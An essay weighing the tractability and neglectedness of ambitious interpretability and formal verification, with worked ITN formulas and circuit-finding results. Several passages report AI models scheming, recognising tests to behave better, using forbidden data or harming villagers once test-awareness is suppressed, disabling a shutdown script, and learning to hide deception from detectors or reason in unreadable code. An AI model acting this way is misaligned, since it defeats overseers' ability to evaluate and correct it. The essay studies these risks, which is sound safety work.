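# Are ambitious interpretability and formal verification worth working on? The arguments about tractability and neglectedness

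## What are the two strategies, and what do "tractable" and "neglected" mean?

Ambitious interpretability and formal verification are two research programmes in AI safety, the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Researchers in ambitious interpretability try to understand completely how a neural network produces its outputs, while those in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Success in either would give stronger grounds for trusting an AI system than good test results. Specialists disagree about whether either can succeed, whether it can do so soon enough, and whether the next person to enter the field would do more good working on something else.

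A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Developers choose the layout of the layers, but a training program sets the weights. It starts with random ones, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs over a very large number of examples, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A large language model has billions of weights. A programmer can usually find the line of code that causes a fault in ordinary software, but a trained network has no such line to find, only the weights and the intermediate numbers (activations) they produce for a given input.

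Developers therefore rely heavily on testing, which can cover only a sample of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces can receive about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts that are just ten pieces long. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and that users got round its safeguards within a day. The paper also gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same, but the estimate no longer holds if human drivers then learn to bully self-driving cars. The problem is worse with an AI system that can tell a test from real use, because the system itself can then behave differently in the two.

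### The two strategies and their pragmatic neighbour

Ambitious interpretability aims "to fully understand how neural networks work", as Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, puts it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It is the most demanding branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collects the field's unsolved questions. Researchers typically look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model finishes a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, but the researchers did not explain the network's other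 main type of component.

A circuit is a hypothesis, and researchers test its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the network computes. One method is to replace all activity outside the circuit with its average value and check whether the model still gets the name right. If it does, the circuit was enough for that behaviour on those sentences. Full understanding would mean explanations of this kind for essentially everything the network does. Nobody has a fully rigorous definition of it, as Gao concedes.

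Pragmatic interpretability uses the same access to a model's internals for a narrower purpose. Researchers pick a safety problem and try to solve it with whatever partial knowledge is enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, argues for this approach, and its leading example comes from the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, bad behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The group's very incomplete understanding of the model's internals didn't matter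 much for this purpose.

Formal verification means trying to prove that a system obeys a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, in every case. For example, an insulin pump's software might read a glucose sensor and set a dose. A tester would try thousands of readings, whereas a verifier would prove that the dose stays below a fixed limit for every reading the sensor can produce. That proof covers only the software. To prove that the patient stays safe, the verifier also needs a mathematical description of how a body responds to insulin, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that description.

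Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach for advanced AI, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It combines a specification of acceptable effects, a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. They want the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. The strongest guarantee they consider is a full proof, but they also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation and, in some cases, an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

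### Impossible, too late, or poor value

Both programmes are hard strategies, meaning that success would give strong assurance about an AI system but nobody knows a complete path to it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts problems like this with projects that are merely large. Giving a laptop to every child would be a vast undertaking, but its cost could be estimated in advance to within a reasonable margin. For a commercially viable fusion reactor, or a written description of human values, even the order of magnitude of the resources needed is unclear. The two strategies here clearly belong with fusion, and Gao himself allows that full understanding "might not even be possible".

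Someone who doubts a hard strategy may be claiming that it is impossible, that it is possible but will come too late, or that it could work but the next researcher would do more good elsewhere. People often conflate these claims, though each depends on quite different evidence.

A problem is impossible if no amount of time or money would be enough to solve it. One commenter on Gao's essay argues, roughly, that ambitious interpretability is impossible because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold. The commenter adds that asking about one behaviour at a time wouldn't help, because being certain of the answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network.

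A method is too late if it starts working only after people need it. Another commenter on the same essay thinks ambitious interpretability could still arrive in time, because there are promising lines of work, powerful AI may be more than a few years away, and AI may do much of the labour. Someone who expects powerful AI within two years could accept all the technical arguments and still reject that conclusion.

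The claim of poor value is a comparison, so someone can hold it and still be quite optimistic about the technical question. Nanda's team say that they cannot rule out success for more ambitious goals given time and investment, and that such work should not stop. They argue that the *marginal* researcher, meaning one more added to those already there, is more likely to have an impact through concrete tasks on modern models. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". A reader could easily take that to mean success is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than the team's essay defends.

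A goal may be worth pursuing even if it can't be fully achieved, since partial results may be useful on their own. A field can also deserve many people in total even if the next person should work elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that compares doing good to mining for gold, imagines one site with a little gold near the surface and another with much more gold deeper down. The first miner should go to the shallow site and the next ten to the deep one. In his view, which site has priority depends on whether the question is about the next miner or all of them.

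### The framework and its formula

Researchers who want to compare problems at the margin often use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. That version was qualitative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, turned it into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it:

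good done per extra resource = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra resource)

The first factor on the right is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. "Share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra person or dollar, which is the quantity we wanted.

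Suppose a field has 100 researchers, so one more increases its resources by 1%. Suppose also that each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, and that each 1% of the problem solved saves 50 lives. Then the extra researcher saves 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 lives. If the field already had 1,000 researchers and the other two factors were the same, one more would increase its resources by only 0.1% and save half a life.

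Importance is how much good a solution would do, whoever finds it. Tractability is what economists call an elasticity, because it relates a proportional change in effort to the progress that results. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. This fraction is an expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. Without that convention, a hard strategy would nearly always score zero. Neglectedness is one divided by the resources already devoted to the problem. Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" because people also use "neglected" to mean that an area should get more resources, which the formula doesn't imply.

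He admits that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, since it multiplies and divides by the same things. It is useful because the pieces are easier to estimate than the whole, though the estimates are still rough. 80,000 Hours score each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. They have reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the totals differ by four points or more, which is at least a hundredfold difference in value. Two research agendas within AI safety could differ in value by a factor of ten, which would matter a lot to a funder, but a two-point gap is too small to rank them with reasonable confidence.

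Cotton-Barratt also reached the same three factors from another direction, which turns out to be more useful for hard strategies. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem yields nothing until total spending reaches some unknown threshold, and then yields everything. If one is ignorant even of the threshold's order of magnitude, each doubling of total spending has about the same chance of reaching it. His simplest estimate for the value of an extra dollar is then

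B × (p ÷ ln *m*) × (1 ÷ R)

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending has grown *m*-fold. B plays the part of importance, 1/R of neglectedness, and the middle term of tractability. For nuclear fusion he tries B = $1,000 billion, R = $5 billion, p = 50% and *m* = 100, and gets about $22 of benefit per dollar.

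If fusion needed 10,000 times the spending to date instead of 100 times, the logarithm would double and the estimate would fall only to $11. If p fell from 50% to 5%, the estimate would fall tenfold. So even great uncertainty about how much work a problem needs has a limited effect on the estimate, while good evidence that the problem is impossible brings it close to zero. Cotton-Barratt's example of an impossible problem is building a perpetual motion machine. He adds a separate correction for problems that can be solved in principle but certainly not soon, such as sending people to other stars.

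His model needs a further change to capture the claim that a strategy will come too late. It assumes that a solution brings benefits every year once found, so a delay loses only some years of benefit. He sets aside cases like breaking a cipher to read a single message. A safety method that must be ready before a dangerous system runs looks more like the cipher, so p has to mean the probability of success *before the deadline*. The claim that a strategy is poor value at the margin is about the whole product rather than any single term, and means that the product is lower than for some alternative.

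### Two weaknesses

The factors are not independent, and careless users count the same fact more than once. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* credits this criticism to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. For example, if few people work on verifying AI systems, an enthusiast might rate the problem as neglected for that reason, important because it remains unsolved, and tractable because nobody has yet tried the easy approaches. Users can avoid this by judging each factor with the others held fixed, for instance by asking how tractable the problem is compared with others that are equally neglected.

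Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is less tractable. 80,000 Hours notes that few people research the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. The number of people in a field doesn't show whether others have overlooked it or judged it too hard. Scores also depend on how a problem is defined, since a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one.

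The other weakness is the assumption that returns diminish smoothly, with each extra researcher achieving a little less than the last. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that some problems yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved, such as eradicating a disease or getting the design of a safe AI exactly right. Early and late contributions to these problems are equally necessary, so the number of people already working on them is no reason to stay away. A proof with one missing step seems to be such a case, and perhaps so is a network that researchers understand except for the part that produces deception.

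The Global Priorities Project piece answers part of this well. It assumes such an all-or-nothing threshold and shows that uncertainty about where the threshold lies makes the *expected* returns roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds a similar chance of reaching it. This answer fails when people do know something about the threshold. If a solution certainly requires a large block of routine work, less effort than that cannot finish the job, and the first few researchers achieve little unless others follow.

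*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) replaces neglectedness with leverage, the ratio of the value of the next unit of work to the average value of the units so far. Leverage can be above one, so this version also covers fields where returns are constant or rising. But using it requires an estimate of how returns change as more work is done, while the older formula needed only a count of people or dollars.

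## What would success give that cheaper methods cannot?

Cotton-Barratt's formula multiplies the benefit of a solution by the chance of finding it. A strategy with a 5% chance of success is therefore worth as much as one with a 50% chance if its benefit is ten times as large and everything else is equal. The benefit here is only the extra assurance beyond what testing, monitoring and partial interpretability would give anyway, not the whole value of a safe AI system. People disagree a lot about how large that extra assurance is.

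### Why understanding might be worth the trouble

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons to aim for full understanding. One is that the same behaviour often fits several explanations. A model that behaves well in every test may have good aims, or it may be scheming, which means behaving well under observation to pursue other aims later. Both explanations predict the same test results, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which he thinks would tell you something, but not reliably. Gao compares it to looking for a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. Each attempt gives a little information, some of it misleading, whereas a debugger can expose many wrong assumptions at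 once.

Gao's other reason is that safety methods have to work on future systems, which will probably look very different from current ones. If developers train away a fault without knowing why the training worked, they can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding the mechanism would give them a better idea of which changes would break the fix.

There is less evidence for this second argument. Nanda's team predicted that classifiers built on interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly didn't. The features came from sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These tools provide far less than a full understanding of the network, so the result doesn't refute Gao, but it suggests that a little more understanding won't automatically make a method more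 robust.

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find most of a model's serious problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found, and scan it again to see whether the treatment was working, as doctors do with an MRI.

Repeatedly scanning a model and training away the problems found could go wrong if the scan is only partial. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that tracks deception, and train the model until the reading falls. The reading may fall because the model has stopped deceiving, or because it now represents deception in a way the detector misses. The training rewards both outcomes equally. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that every approach that finds a signal and optimises against it is limited in this way. Developers can slow the shift towards undetected deception by keeping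 the signal out of the training objective and consulting it only when they choose between methods, but that still favours models that hide deception well.

The commenter expects ambitious interpretability, if it succeeds, to achieve much more than less ambitious methods. Researchers could find out why a model deceives people and correct the cause. A fuller account of the network may also be harder to fool, but this is untested because nobody has a full account of any large model.

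### What a proof offers

A run of successful tests supports only a limited claim about a system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Getting below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. All the tests would also have to resemble real use, which they don't if an AI system can recognise them as tests.

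A proof covers every case in its mathematical model, including cases that no tester thought of and cases that an attacker would look for. Such a proof can be short. For example, if the last step of an insulin pump's software reduces any dose above the limit to the limit, a single argument covers every possible sensor reading.

Proofs also reduce how much people need to trust each other. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a fairly small program can check that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, whether or not the author is honest. A regulator could check a company's proof, or one government another's, whereas a reader of a company's test report has to trust that the company ran the tests properly and left nothing out. People could also check proofs written by an AI system, which would let them use the work of a system they didn't trust. This is a large part of the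 appeal of guaranteed safe AI.

Whoever checks the proof still has to confirm that the system in use is the one the proof covers. They must also accept the specification and the world model, and critics doubt that anyone can write adequate ones for the open world.

### What a cheap method did for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good test of how much partial understanding can achieve. In the audit, misbehaviour reappeared once researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the wider investigation.

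The researchers found that, over training, a feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" became more active on prompts meant to tempt the model into misconduct. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a feature for "rationalism and AI safety" also grew stronger. The researchers then suppressed features like these and reran their behavioural tests.

In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure and had access to 4.1 million user records marked "do not use". It normally left the records out, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used them while writing that this violated the data policy. In another scenario, the model managed a mine whose toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. It normally identified the situation as a test and refused to continue, but with the feature suppressed,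 it continued and put production first.

In these experiments, the model never misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. So some of the improvement was probably real, even though the score of zero was misleading.

The audit supports the pragmatists in one important way, because researchers repaired a broken safety test without understanding much about the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that sparse autoencoders, after years of work, did no better here than a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a researcher's running notes, gives an example of such a pair, in which one prompt presents a scenario as fiction and the other as real.

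However, the audit did not answer the question Gao raises. A scheming model would behave better in tests on purpose, but Anthropic points out a more innocent possibility, that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Suppressing the features would make behaviour worse in either case. The researchers also gave an earlier version of the model 100 tempting prompts, ten times each. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of the features predicted misconduct only weakly, so most of the variation had other causes. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism and suggests circuit-finding as one way to study it, which is the sort of work ambitious interpretability involves.

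Nanda's team report that many directions, when subtracted, stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. A model that stops mentioning tests may therefore still recognise them. Researchers also have to rule out that subtracting a direction causes bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

The problem remained after the audit. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 independently, could not rule out that the model's low deception rate was partly due to its recognising tests. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had so far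 affected its behaviour only modestly.

After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic recommended that developers make audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release, but it also saw a strong need for more realistic tests. It thought that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world. That seems right, and it also applies to ambitious interpretability if researchers only explain behaviour on test prompts.

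### Could other methods do the same job?

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) argues that almost anything people want from interpretability is probably easier to get without it. If a company announced that it had found deception in a language model, Segerie expected that the discovery would have come mainly from ordinary prompting. He preferred to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because he thought the first human-level systems would have to write down at least some of any plan complicated enough to be catastrophic.

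A later investigation by Nanda's team fits this view. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment, and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers investigated this without needing to look inside the model. They read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

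Segerie also thought the field was nowhere near being able to audit a model for deception. He cited the researcher Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, in which only the top two gave any means of combating deception, and he judged that the field had reached level two. Later progress could answer this objection, but two of his others are more fundamental.

First, a list of features doesn't reveal what a system will do. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting dangerous objects. Second, a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but it might still take the chance if one came.

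I think the second objection is more damaging to partial methods than to ambitious ones. A detector that reads the model's current activity would find nothing, because that activity would contain nothing to detect. Fully understanding the weights would have to include understanding how the network responds to inputs it hasn't yet received, which is part of why it is so hard.

Segerie doubts that interpretability helps people anticipate future systems. He points to grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers first noticed grokking from the network's performance, and only then explained it by looking inside. He also warns that success would leave many dangers in place, since we understand atomic bombs fully and they can still kill us. He adds that knowing how networks work can help people build more powerful ones.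 For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, led to better network designs. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists the same discovery among the field's successes.

Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, otherwise concedes a good deal to the critics. In August 2025 he wrote that gains in safety had come mostly from behavioural testing, adjustments to training and good software design. For example, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required analysing the model's circuits. Less than two months later, the Sonnet 4.5 audit came closer to the success story that Potts said he lacked, although it used pragmatic methods.

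If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them. He notes that number theory seemed to have no practical use until modern encryption. That example is a fair warning against dismissing basic research, but the same argument could be made for almost any research programme, so it doesn't show that interpretability deserves more people than its rivals.

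### Can interpretability detect deception?

People disagree most sharply about whether success would help detect deception. The usual argument for interpretability is that a clever AI system can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, says he no longer accepts this argument. He thinks its supporters judge testing more strictly than interpretability. Current interpretability tools make errors and miss things. Proving that a network contains no deceptive circuit is especially hard, because someone who understands 99% of it doesn't know what the other 1% does.

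Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any method from present research directions will achieve that against systems far more intelligent than people. He would still use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since even a flawed method helps if it fails in different cases from the others. He is not very confident in his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might transform the field.

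One reply proposes that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a working system from their explanation and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Nanda answers that the new system could still inherit more from the original than researchers realise, for instance through the exact values of the activations. Many small rules that each make sense might also combine into something that doesn't. But his main concern is whether anyone can get that far, and he allows that the idea "seems plausibly helpful" if they could. So he and this critic disagree mostly about how likely success is, and less about its value than the essay's title suggests.

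Another view is that much less than full understanding would be enough. On this view, a fairly well-aligned model will either help people align its successors or fake its cooperation, so interpretability only has to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. I don't find this convincing as it stands, because a model that had learned to hide its deception from the measuring tool would also produce a low and falling reading.

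A better argument for looking inside models is that the experiments that make cheaper methods look strong may not carry over to real products. In some of these experiments, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and then get it to reveal the goal just by asking. Companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly, so the outputs of those products may be less trustworthy than those of experimental models, and their internals could be more reliable. This wouldn't hold for long if companies began to train against the internals as well.

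Reading the chain of thought, the method Segerie favours, may stop working too. A researcher in AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they are scheming, replied to Nanda that future models might well reason in an internal code that people can't read. The researcher doesn't conclude that interpretability should replace this method, however, and prefers safeguards that limit what the system can do. Evidence from a model's internals might also fail to persuade other people that the model is deceptive, and knowing that a model is scheming isn't enough to use it safely.

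### What full success would add

The difference between partial and full success is largest when a test finds nothing. Suppose one advanced system in ten is a schemer, and a partial method catches 80% of schemers and never raises a false alarm. A system that passes still has about a 2% chance of being a schemer (0.02 ÷ 0.92). That is much lower than 10%, but still a poor basis for trusting a system that could cause a catastrophe. If a near-complete method missed only one schemer in a thousand, a system that passed would have about a one in 9,000 chance of being a schemer.

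A second partial method would help. If it also caught 80% of schemers and its failures were independent of the first method's, the chance that a system passing both was a schemer would be about 0.4%. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent, since a system that can hide from one method may also be able to hide from the other.

Partial understanding can therefore be enough to find a fault or repair a test, as it was for Sonnet 4.5. Full understanding would also let people rule out a fault and identify what caused the faults they found.

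Formal verification would also let us prove that a system's actions stay within safe limits without having to establish whether the system is scheming. Segerie asks whether reading a psychopath's mind would make anyone feel safe, and says that the first step would still be to confine him. A proof is more like the confinement. It can also be useful when it covers only part of the problem. For example, a proof that the insulin pump never exceeds its dose limit is complete for that property, though it doesn't show that the pump delivers enough insulin.

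## How far has ambitious interpretability got?

Researchers' results so far are the best evidence about whether full understanding is tractable. In 2022 they could explain most of one narrow behaviour in a small language model. By late 2025 they could explain comparable behaviours with much simpler circuits, but only in models they had trained in a special way that takes a lot of compute. In January 2026 they still couldn't fully explain an ordinary network with 432 weights.

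### How researchers find a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. One test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left. The researchers wanted to know whether the network does something similar.

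The researchers worked backwards from the output. The model gives every possible next word a score, and on average the right name scores 3.56 higher than the wrong one, or odds of about 35 to 1. To find the heads behind this gap, they ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran it on the original, replacing one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from the copy. If the gap shrank, that head had been passing on information about which name to choose.

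Three heads near the end of the network attended mostly to "Mary" and copied it to the output. When the researchers simulated these heads attending to other names, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for what steered these heads towards "Mary" and found four earlier heads that turned their attention away from "John". Those four took input from heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. The network seems to follow roughly the same procedure a person would.

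The finished circuit had 26 heads. To test its faithfulness, the researchers fixed the output of every head outside the circuit at its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about the names but keeps what the sentences have in common. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the gap between the two names was still 87% of its original size.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out a lot. When the researchers disabled the three copying heads, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They therefore added a stricter test, in which removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should make both worse by the same amount. This roughly held for random sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for sets that would make the results differ most, they found differences as large as 3.09, nearly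 the size of the original gap. A cruder circuit without the backup heads did about as well on the first test, so that test alone couldn't have shown which circuit was more accurate.

The circuit also leaves out the layers of neurons called MLPs, although disabling all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

### Models with most of their weights set to zero

One reason circuits are so messy is that a single neuron in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent superposition by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about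 one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a search algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value.

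The circuit for closing quotations is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Deleting small circuits like this one while leaving the rest of the model alone made performance on the tasks collapse, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

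Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Wang and colleagues had also used their circuit to construct sentences that misled GPT-2, but they acknowledged that someone could have found those sentences without it. The prediction about long lists is more impressive because it follows from a specific and slightly odd detail of the mechanism.

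In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these results with the 2022 circuit. That circuit had over two dozen heads with 64 channels each (a channel is one of the separate numbers a head handles), or more than 1,600 channels in total. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a slightly harder test, because the averages came from all the training data. The 2022 test took its averages from the task's own sentences, which gave the circuit whatever those sentences had in common.

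This comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. In 2022 the researchers kept or dropped whole heads, so their total includes any channels that the task doesn't use. The later team chose three circuits to work through by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day. Most importantly, the team trained its models to be interpretable, whereas GPT-2 was an existing model. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. In a fairer comparison in the paper, the team ran the same search on an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code, and its circuits were about 16 times larger. That is a substantial improvement for the new method, but well short of the "orders of magnitude" in Gao's essay.

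A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They suggest two ways round this. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that recur in ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activity between the two. In an early trial, the researchers altered the part of the sparse model that stores the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second trial gave a weaker effect. If bridges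 worked for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, researchers could study it without making a sparse copy of everything a large model can do.

Even in a sparse model, explaining a circuit leaves much of the network unexplained. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The main components of the bracket counter have 283 such connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao concedes in the essay that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

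A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, is more encouraging on this point. It examines weights one at a time instead of starting from a task. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, though not all, had an explanation of their own, which was not true of ordinary models. The models were small.

### Sparse autoencoders

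Most developers won't pay hundreds of times more for a model that is easier to read, so researchers have put far more effort into tools for existing models. The most popular has been the sparse autoencoder, which approximates the list of numbers *x* that a layer produces as

*x* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that the tool has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern on the current input. The dictionary can have millions of patterns, far more than there are numbers in *x*. Training penalises inaccurate approximations and the use of many patterns at once, so only a few strengths are above zero for any given input. Researchers label a pattern, or feature, by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

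Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's internal activity only approximately. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on them and found designs with lower error for the same number of active features. But a significant error remains, and the team sees no sign of it going away. It is unclear how much the error matters, since the missing activity might be noise or might be what an auditor was looking for.

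The practical results were mostly poor. The classifiers handled unfamiliar data no better, and the team reports similarly weak results on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing, and to help extract a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for unexpected discoveries, but that someone with a definite question usually does better by building a dataset to answer it. The team gave the tool lower priority because it didn't seem useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into it.

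This counts against full understanding, because researchers had tried sparse autoencoders harder than any other approach, but it doesn't count equally against every approach. Gao and colleagues argued that the circuits found with tools like sparse autoencoders may partly reflect the tool's abstractions instead of the model's real mechanism. Weight-sparse training avoids that problem because researchers study the model's weights directly instead of an approximation.

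### Circuit tracing in large models

Anthropic's circuit tracing uses a related kind of dictionary to explain single answers from commercial models. Researchers replace the network's neurons with learned features that imitate them, then graph how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output for one prompt. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find that a model's explanation of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them.

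When they published circuit tracing in 2025, they wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, which they had chosen themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to one word rather than another. The connections it finds across prompts are also noisy, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. This makes it hard to rule out a behaviour, because a graph of one answer is weak evidence of what the model would do with a different prompt. Gao still counts circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability, and sees it as giving up some rigour to reach the largest models.

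### Small networks that nobody has fully explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, thinks ambitious interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks of 8 to 1,408 weights that each do a simple task. In the family ARC has studied longest, a network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest.

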